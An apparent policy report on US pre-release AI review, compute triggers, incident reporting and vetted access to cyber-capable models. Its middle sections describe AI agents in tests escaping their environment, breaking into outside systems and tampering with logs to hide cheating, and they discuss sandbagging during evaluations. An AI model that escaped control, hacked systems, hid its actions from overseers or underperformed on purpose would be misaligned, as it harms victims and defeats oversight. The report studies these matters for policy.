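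The June order gave the main role to the NSA. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, is only one of the bodies that the officials in charge must consult. De Mooy also mentions a report that, days after the signing, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. If so, Americans no longer get assessments from their own government like the ones Britain's AISI still publishes about American models.

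### A framework that only some companies have seen

On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the finished version with a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) says the companies present agreed to the arrangement.

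Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the best account of the framework's contents, citing unnamed people briefed on that meeting. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and only a limited number of government employees may use it. Officials from several agencies take part, and they encouraged companies to send versions close to the ones the companies plan to release.

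The "state of the art" standard rises as models improve. A model that could attack a weakly defended company network was exceptional in April 2026, but a new model with the same ability could fall outside the framework a year later because better ones exist. It could do just as much harm, except where defenders had improved.

The framework also excludes open models, even though nobody can recall them after release. A company could avoid review by publishing its weights, although few would give away their most valuable product for that reason. The exclusion probably matters little at present, since the strongest open-weight models are less capable than the closed ones and many come from Chinese developers who would be unlikely to volunteer. It would become a serious gap if an American company published the weights of a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

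Keeping the framework private also makes it harder for companies to join. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that companies outside the briefings will not volunteer for a process they know too little about. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that groups on the left and right want the text published.

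### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that companies left out of the programme cannot know why. The group asked for the procedure, the participants, the criteria for access and the legal basis, but not the classified benchmark or threshold.

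In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index:

| Withheld record | Pages | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July |
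| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners had clearance for early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September |

The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified information. But in August, the White House official defended keeping the framework private by saying that unclassified material need not be "broadcast". Officials may have classified the document later, or the White House official may have spoken imprecisely. The government is asking a court to accept that no part of the framework's seven pages of procedure can safely be released. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

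In the index, the government justified withholding the 28 messages by saying that the partner names come from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. So the trusted partners seem to be mostly companies' existing customers, which would make it hard for a small hospital or a volunteer maintainer to get onto a list. For the framework's legal authority, the government cited a draft written nine days before the president signed the order.

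### GPT-5.6 and the two-week wait

The government influenced releases before the framework existed. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, as a later section explains. Two weeks later, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready for general release but gave it only to a small group of partners.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 June | Earliest date on the withheld messages about trusted partners |
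| 26 June | OpenAI opens a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has cleared a broad launch |
| 9 July | OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 publicly |
| 31 July | Date on the finished framework |

OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand, and was limiting access "at their request". It also told the government who the partners were. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the request as pressure and warns that such limits could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals.

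The public launch came 13 days after the preview, a modest delay. But the order describes a review in which the developer offers the government access, and it contains nothing about officials clearing a public launch. Neither the government nor OpenAI has published the test that GPT-5.6 had to pass, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delay made anyone safer.

Google also gave the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, according to *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Google announced this on 21 July, also before the framework was finished.

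### Is this licensing in practice?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has built a licensing system without a law, deciding which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. The think tank says developers comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, similarly calls the arrangement "soft compliance". *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026) reports her view that a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk.

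Critics also fear political abuse. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election, or holds back a company's model while a rival backed by the president's family releases its own. It points to the government's separate legal fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department has tried to label a supply chain risk. From the right, the James Madison Institute warns that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whoever inherits it.

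The administration answers that the framework is voluntary and that the order rules out a licence. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen the country's cyber defences while keeping its lead in AI. The administration's answer has some merit, since the order sets no penalty for refusing, the leading developers helped to shape the framework, and Commerce used a separate legal power against Anthropic.

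A licence normally means that a company needs permission and faces a penalty for going ahead without it. In June and July, OpenAI waited for permission. The export order had shown that the government could remove a model from the market at short notice, whether or not officials threatened OpenAI with this. "De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of the GPT-5.6 release. It is harder to say whether the term fits the months since the framework took effect, because no developer is publicly known to have refused a review, and the government does not publish how many models it has reviewed or delayed.

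In some respects the informal system is worse for developers than a licence would be. A licensing law would normally include published standards and a right of appeal to a court. Under the informal system, a company has no formal decision to challenge, and complaining publicly risks annoying the officials who will review its next model.

### The American reporting duty that ended in 2025

The United States once legally required AI developers to report to the government. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government gather information from industry for national defence. The order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the calculations a computer performs during training. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protections for the model's weights, and the results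 of safety tests in which experts tried to misuse the model.

Biden's order required developers to give the government notice and information, but not to wait or ask for approval. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finished a rule to make the reports quarterly. Seventeen months later, his administration asked for voluntary access to the models themselves, which Biden's order had not required.

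### Binding rules in Europe, the US states and China

| Rule | Trigger | What the developer must provide | Can officials refuse a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Notice to the Commission within two weeks | No, but they can restrict the model later |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | A public report by the release date | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Public safety information, similar to California's | No |
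| China's generative AI rules | A public service that could influence opinion | A security assessment and a filing | Yes, in practice |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. Because developers plan large training runs in advance, the notice can arrive well before release. The developer may argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its capabilities or reach.

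Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and protect them against theft. They do not need the Commission's permission to release them. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU therefore gets early notice and can act later, but it sets no fixed waiting period after the notice.

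California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they deploy it. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Such risks include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model that only makes human hackers much faster may not meet that definition. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

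New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers then amended it to follow California's law more closely. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. Neither state requires developers to wait for a government test before releasing a model.

China comes closest to requiring government approval before release. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service "with public opinion attributes" must carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. Although the rules call this a filing, regulators examine the service, and companies generally wait for a registration number before they launch. The assessments focus on the content the service produces, including political content, and do little to measure whether a model can break into a network,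 so even a strict review can miss the hacking risk. The rules also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China.

### The weakness of a compute trigger

A statement by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, undermines the 10²⁶ threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, he wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If he counted operations as the laws do, the revoked federal duty would not have covered those models, and California would not require a model report for them.

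The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, and may have covered these models, but a training total reported only as under 10²⁶ could fall on either side of it. Even a low threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. If the computation needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take fewer than 10²⁵ in a little over two years.

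Kaplan added that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high. Outsiders would therefore have assumed the law covered models it did not. A regulator that uses compute to decide which models a law covers has to trust the developer's count or get access to its records.

De Mooy notes that developers can also get around a compute threshold by planning a training run to stay just below it, or by cheaply improving a finished model with further training. She still considers compute useful as a first screen because it is measurable and known in advance. The Federal Register text of the June order avoids the problem by using capabilities instead of compute, but that creates other problems.

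One remedy is to attach the duty to the company. A rule could require any developer that spends more than a set amount on computing each year to give notice of every major new model, even one it trained cheaply. Small companies would be exempt until their spending passed that amount. The rule would miss a small company that made a breakthrough, so regulators would still need the power to require notice of individual models.

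### Capability triggers, secrecy and gaming

A capability trigger is circular, because officials have to test a model to find out whether they should test it. It works best as a second step, after the developer has filed a simple notice that the model exists.

There is good reason to keep the test itself secret, because developers could train on leaked tasks, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would then mean little. But the public could still see a description of the threshold. OpenAI publishes its definition of "Critical" but not every task it uses to test for it. De Mooy notes that export rules have long given exact public limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

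Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can spot a mistake. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes the complaint that most staff at AI companies lack security clearances. The engineers who know a model best may therefore be unable to find out why the government considers it dangerous.

A developer that wanted a low score could submit an early version, provide weak supporting software or cap the model's budget. It could also leave out an ability and add it in an update after the review. The model itself might deliberately do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call "sandbagging." Testers can compare the model's results with those of earlier versions, train it briefly on the tasks to bring out hidden ability, and test it again after release. The framework prefers near-final versions, which helps, but the review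 is voluntary, and a developer faces no penalty for submitting an earlier one.

### What thirty days of testing can find

Thirty days is plenty of time to run existing hacking tests. A typical successful attack on AISI's hardest range takes 15.4 hours, so testers could run 46 attacks one after another, and many more in parallel. They could also try to jailbreak the safeguards and check the developer's own results.

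Building a new test can take months, so an agency that waits for a dangerous model before designing its tests will be too late. A month of testing also can't show what users could do with a model and better tools six months later.

Rare behaviour is especially hard to find. If something never happens in *n* independent trials, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. If testers run a model 3,000 times and it never attacks a system without permission, the true rate could still be almost one in 1,000. At ten million sessions a day, that would allow close to 10,000 such attacks daily. Real sessions differ from test sessions, so the true number could be much higher or lower, but a month of testing without a failure cannot rule out a rare one in a model that millions of people use.

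De Mooy also criticises reviews that look at one model at a time. Many agents may work together, use other companies' tools and pass on permissions. Their combined behaviour depends on whoever sets up the system, possibly long after the review.

The waiting period is also useful when nothing new is found, because it gives selected defenders time to search their own systems with the model before attackers can use it. Some can fix a serious flaw in that time, as curl did, but others will still have a backlog after 30 days.

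### Models that stay inside the company

Most of these rules depend on a release, so they may not cover a model that its developer uses only internally. The June order lets a developer ask about a model still under development, but the 30-day access period is counted back from a planned release, so it has no start date if the company never plans one.

A review just before launch leaves a serious gap, because it would have come too late for the July break-in by OpenAI's agents and the cryptographic discoveries announced in December.

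California has the strictest rule on internal use. Large developers must send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. These summaries are useful, but a developer can train a model and start using it well within three months. In Europe, a developer may have to notify the Commission during training, but the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It is legally unsettled how far that exclusion applies to a powerful model used inside the company.

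A better trigger for notification about internal use would be when a developer first gives a new model broad access to the developer's own systems or to the internet. The developer could then send a short confidential notice with the main test results and containment measures, and a fuller one before release.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress could replace the informal system with a law. De Mooy describes one proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, as combining transparency duties, independent audits and security testing. Its threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, so it would not have covered most of the year's Claude models.

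Two other bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, deal more directly with when a government may stop a model. Gao reports that the Frontier Act has bipartisan support in the House. The Center for American Progress calls the two bills early attempts to address some of the problems it raises. The Center wants the president to have a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

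The companies disagree about what a law should contain. According to Gao, Anthropic wants mandatory testing and a government power to block high-risk models, and it opposes overriding state laws unless the federal replacement is at least as strong. OpenAI wants a single national standard. Google proposes an industry-backed body under federal oversight to check voluntary safety audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early limits on open-weight models. These positions partly reflect commercial interests, since large companies can more easily afford demanding tests and limits on open models would help companies that sell closed ones.

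The James Madison Institute prefers to build on existing arrangements. It cites a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier under which developers would agree to give CAISI access to models with important new capabilities a few weeks before release. This would need no new law and would probably work with developers who want to cooperate, but it gives the government no way to deal with those who don't.

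A legal duty to notify seems justified for the few companies training the most capable models. The burden on them is small, and notice lets officials warn defenders and prepare tests. Mandatory testing for up to 30 days is also reasonable for models that pass a capability screen, provided the developer may release the model afterward unless the government persuades a court to block it. The case for requiring approval of every model is much weaker while the tests are this uncertain and the officials who run them publish neither their standards nor their results.

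## What must developers report after an AI system causes a cyber incident?

Several times in 2026, AI models broke into other organisations' computers while their developers were still testing them. In the best-documented cases, the victims learned who was responsible days or months later.

### Who finds out first

A developer may have an incident to report because a customer misused its model, the model went beyond its instructions, or somebody stole the weights.

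EU rules can require a developer to report a serious breach to which its model contributed, while California generally requires a report only if the harm is catastrophic. The victim may also have to report, for example under the EU's 72-hour rule for breaches of personal data. When a customer uses a hosted model to attack a company, the provider may notice before anyone else. The victim sees an intrusion but often can't tell that a model was involved. With an open-weight model, the victim may be the only one who notices anything.

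When a model exceeds its instructions during a test, the developer has the logs, but they are useful only if someone reviews them. The developer's reporting duties are least certain in these cases because lawmakers wrote the main reporting rules with released models in mind.

A theft of model weights can go unnoticed for a long time because the thief copies the files and leaves the originals in place. If anyone discovers the theft, the developer is likely to be first. The EU's code of practice lists such thefts as reportable. California requires a report only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, which is too late for the report to be much use as a warning. A company listed on a US stock exchange must also tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material.

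### The break-ins of 2026

In July OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype when the models escaped their test environment and searched for the test's answers. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI later found that the models had run code on 41 of the workers that serve the site's datasets, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026).

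Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement and did not know whose agent it was.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop its agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July the company found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. It shut the service down but resumed hacking tests two days later. It did not connect its models to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day.

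That announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found that Claude models had broken into three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing company had left the connection open. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another case, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 outside computers. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

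The slowest disclosure concerned Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that the government gave parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

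| Incident | Break-in | Developer knew | Victim told | Delay after break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 days from the start |
| Anthropic's three cases | April or later | 24 July | 27 July, two of three reached | At least 88 days for the earliest |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 83 days |

The Australian prime minister said OpenAI took "way too long" to report the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Up to 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and it then knew for another 29 days without telling the agency. A reporting deadline could have removed most of those 29 days, but OpenAI would have needed to check its logs sooner to shorten the first period.

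These are also only the incidents that became public. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks.

### Anthropic's pause in outside testing

After its discoveries in July, Anthropic stopped outside organisations from running hacking tests on its unreleased models. It also briefly paused its own tests. Reuters reported that the pause on outside testing lasted "several weeks", and Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had ended. For part of the summer, Anthropic could therefore test its new models for dangerous hacking ability while independent testers could not.

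A pause was reasonable because the break-ins had started in an outside company's test environment and nobody had fixed the problem yet. On 4 August, Britain's AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its own tests, in which it had deliberately given the model internet access. In an AISI test of seven models, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project.

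But a few weeks is a long time when the US framework gives the government only 30 days with a new model. *Policy Pulse* complained that outside testing had narrowed in the same week that OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" and Google released a specialised hacking model to selected defenders.

The new conditions also have drawbacks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to use a hardened environment, normally without internet access, and to try to break out of it before the real test. It also asks them to state in every prompt what the model may touch and to monitor each run as it happens. These precautions are sensible, but a university group will find them harder to afford than a large company will. Tests without internet access are also less realistic, though Anthropic may allow access if testers can reliably stop a model that strays. A government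 could reduce the cost by running a secure facility for independent testers to share.

### What the laws require

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A "serious incident"; the code includes serious cyber breaches and stolen weights | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 5 days for a cyber breach and 2 for critical infrastructure | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Officials must protect trade secrets |
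| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", usually involving injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | Up to $1 million per violation | Exempt from public records requests |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | 72 hours | Office within the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Limits on public release |
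| US federal law on critical infrastructure (2022) | A substantial cyber incident at a covered operator | 72 hours, once CISA's rule takes effect | CISA | Subpoena, then court action | Exempt from public records requests |

No federal law requires an AI developer, as a developer, to report cyber incidents its model causes on other people's systems. The 2022 law in the last row requires the operator that was attacked to report, so reporting depends on the victim noticing the attack.

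The EU has the broadest duty, but its scope is unclear. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. It does not mention hacking. The code of practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, adds serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The developer's first report on such a breach is due within five days of learning that its model was involved. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

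Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be before a developer must report it. OpenAI submitted one report that the Act may not have required, according to Hennis (2026) in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. In a different case, the RubyGems incident, the Commission confirmed that it was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report.

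None of the three AI laws in the table requires the developer to tell the victim, though OpenAI and Anthropic did so voluntarily. The legal omission is strange because the victim, unlike a regulator, can change its passwords and fix the vulnerability.

### Which duties applied to the Hugging Face breach?

OpenAI connected its models to the break-in on 20 July, so each deadline would run from that day.

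| Duty | Report due | Did it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 25 July | Probably, though the research exemption is in dispute |
| California's SB 53 | 4 August | Probably not |
| New York's RAISE Act | 23 July | No, not yet in force |
| Federal duty on AI developers | None | No such duty exists |

Under California's SB 53, a critical safety incident normally requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nothing like that happened at Hugging Face. One other trigger might fit. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI found that some of its models had tried to hide their cheating by tampering with their logs. But the trigger excludes deception that a test was designed to elicit, and the state would also have to prove the increase in catastrophic risk. The July issue of *Policy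 Pulse* points to a report by the broadcaster KQED on how the incident fell outside California's law.

The EU could not yet have fined OpenAI for missing its deadline, because the Commission's enforcement powers began eight days later. The later Cyber Resilience Act might not have helped either, because it requires a "malicious actor" and a runaway test agent may not be one.

OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before any of these deadlines. An earlier trigger would have made more difference. If the five days had run from 5 July, when the company discovered that agents had taken over one of its services, a report would have been due on 10 July, the day before the break-in at Hugging Face began. A regulator could hardly have prevented the break-in with one day's notice, but having to write the report might have made someone senior at OpenAI ask whether to restart the tests. OpenAI says that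 the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time how significant the agents' activity was.

### Does the EU's research exemption cover a model under test?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it reaches the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how this limit applies to a model that escapes from a closed test. The limit probably doesn't settle whether such a test is exempt, because the Act defines real-world testing as a trial outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data, and OpenAI had meant to keep its models inside the test environment.

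Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, says the Act plainly does not apply to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official partly disagrees, saying that the Commission will not police the tests themselves but that the Act can apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official adds that Hugging Face has customers in the EU. 黃 (2026) reports both views in *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*.

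The official's argument is appealing as policy but hard to find in the text, because the exemption depends on whether the model has reached the market, not on whom it harms. The Commission has two better arguments. One is that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, two days before the break-in. If Europeans could use it by then, at least one of the two models was no longer being tested "prior to" its release. OpenAI could reply that the unreleased prototype caused most of the damage.

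Article 55 also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks from the "development" of those models as well as from their use. A company that already sells such models in Europe could therefore breach the Act by failing to foresee what a test might do. The Commission seems to be considering something like this. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites people familiar with the matter who say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment.

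Apollo Research, a safety organisation, has argued more broadly that the Act can apply once a developer puts an AI system to work inside the company. That reading would cover a model that helps staff write code, but it is less convincing for a model the developer is only testing.

These arguments may soon be tested for the first time. The AI Office found the documents that the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). By late November each company had answered two rounds of requests. In the second, the office asked how many incidents had occurred and how many had affected the EU, and the Commission has refused to publish the numbers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies, and it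 has not found either company in breach.

Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. It would be especially hard to apply the Act to a break-in carried out entirely by an unreleased model. Lawmakers could close the gap by keeping ordinary research exempt but ending the exemption when a model gains unauthorised access to a system outside its developer's control.

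### Should reporting be compulsory?

Anthropic's review is the best evidence that prompt reporting helps. The company began it two days after OpenAI's announcement and had found all three intrusions, some of them months old, by the end of the next day. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the victims might still not know about them.

That disclosure was voluntary, and OpenAI also published a long and fairly candid technical report in August. But a company that reports voluntarily decides what counts as serious and when to disclose it, and the Medicare and wiki cases show how that can go wrong. Fortune (2026) reported, while OpenAI was still investigating, that executives at other AI companies were demanding more detail. OpenAI brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved, but an official investigator could go further and question the staff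 who let the tests continue.

Air accident investigation offers a model. The US National Transportation Safety Board can compel evidence but does not punish anyone, and its reports cannot be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The nearest US equivalent for hacking incidents, the Cyber Safety Review Board, had no power to compel evidence, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. Congress's quickest response to the July breach, the AI Kill Switch Act, is about shutting models down.

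A duty to report failed attempts would overwhelm regulators, because agents constantly try things that fail. OpenAI's review, which found the Medicare case, covered billions of runs. Limiting the duty to successful, unauthorised access to an outsider's system would mostly solve this problem. Only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed would have met that test, and they would have produced three reports.

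Legal exposure is a more serious objection. A person who did what these models did could face prosecution, and victims might sue the developer. Lawyers therefore have reason to delay a report and remove anything that looks like an admission. OpenAI hired some of its outside experts to assist its lawyers, an arrangement companies often use to keep findings out of court. To reassure companies, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That assurance helps companies in the EU, but it does not bind American courts.

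Early reports can also be wrong. On 30 July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a model alignment failure. A month later it said they reflected both. Developers should therefore limit a first report to what happened and to whom, and explain the causes later. A short first report would also do less damage if it leaked, which matters because these incidents often involve unpatched flaws. For example, the models that reached Hugging Face got out of OpenAI's network through a zero-day in another company's product.

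On balance, the case for a narrow, compulsory reporting duty is strong. A developer should tell the victim and a named authority within about 72 hours of learning that its model has broken into someone else's system, and later explain the causes to an investigator whose findings nobody can use in a damages suit. Governments would have to give developers a contact point staffed at all hours. The duty should also include regular checks of test logs, since a company could otherwise avoid reporting by not looking for incidents.

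### The 2015 liability shield

The Gold Eagle clearinghouse depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets a company monitor its own systems for threats and share "cyber threat indicators" with other companies and the federal government. These are technical details such as an attacker's methods, the addresses an attack came from, or the vulnerability it used. Before sharing, the company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. If it follows the rules, nobody can sue it for the monitoring or the sharing. To get that protection when it shares electronically with the government, it generally must use the Department of Homeland Security's system.

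The law also reduces the legal risk of sharing information. Companies can exchange indicators without breaking antitrust law. The public cannot obtain the information through a records request, and regulators generally cannot use it to punish the company that supplied it.

But the shield covers only the sharing, and the company remains liable for the harm it describes. If OpenAI had sent the government the technical traces of its agents' attack, Hugging Face could still have sued over the break-in, though not over the sharing. An account of why a model misbehaved, or of who decided to let a test continue, may not count as a threat indicator. The law also does not cover sharing with foreign governments, so it would not have protected OpenAI's email to the Australian agency.

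Congress let the law lapse for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 and has since extended it for short periods. The latest extension, part of a stopgap spending law, moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. If Congress does not extend the law again, information that companies share after that date will not be protected, though information they shared earlier still will be. *Policy Pulse* argues that repeated short extensions already discourage sharing, because lawyers cannot tell whether the protection will last.

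## Can developers limit access to vetted users instead?

A reporting duty takes effect only after a model has done harm. Developers also try to prevent harm by choosing who may use a model's hacking capabilities. Under staged access, a developer first makes those capabilities available only to selected defenders, then widens access.

A developer can withhold the whole model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026, or only some of its abilities. In June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public but routed risky security requests to an older model. It planned to give a smaller group Mythos 5, which Fortune (2026) describes as a version of Fable 5 without some of the safeguards.

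### How vetting works

Applicants to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) first prove who they are. Individuals show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants also describe their security work. An organisation's own attack-testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance.

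Approved users meet fewer refusals. Hosted models usually have both filters that screen requests and training to decline some of them. Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of OpenAI's programme, removes the filters. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is trained to refuse less and reserved for the higher tier, Daybreak Red, completed 95%. Blue may help much more with everyday defensive work, which this test did not measure.

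Developers cannot tell from an identity check what a person will do later, and an attacker may hijack an approved account. OpenAI therefore requires individual members to use a physical security key. Anthropic requires organisations to replace API keys, the passwords that programs use, at least every seven days. It also limits its two higher tiers to 75 and 25 users per organisation.

Anthropic normally keeps records of members' use to check for abuse. These records are sensitive because a security team's sessions can describe unfixed flaws. Some organisations are exempt, and Anthropic plans to let others store the data on systems they control. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees a violation of its policies, but the user would still have any exploit they had already copied.

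### Glasswing, Daybreak and Fairwind

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each run a programme of this kind:

| | Project Glasswing, as launched | Daybreak Blue | Fairwind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Invited organisations that build or run critical software | Individuals and organisations doing authorised defensive work | Governments, critical infrastructure operators and core technology platforms first |
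| What they receive | Mythos Preview and usage credits | Fewer refusals on models up to GPT-6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and a tool that finds and fixes flaws |
| Main duties | Defensive use; findings confidential at first | Test only authorised systems; no resale | Internal security teams only; track staff use; no resale |
| Published about selection | Its purpose and the launch partners' names | General factors | Priority groups and background checks |

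Glasswing began on 7 April with 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) roughly estimates that, for most of these members, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

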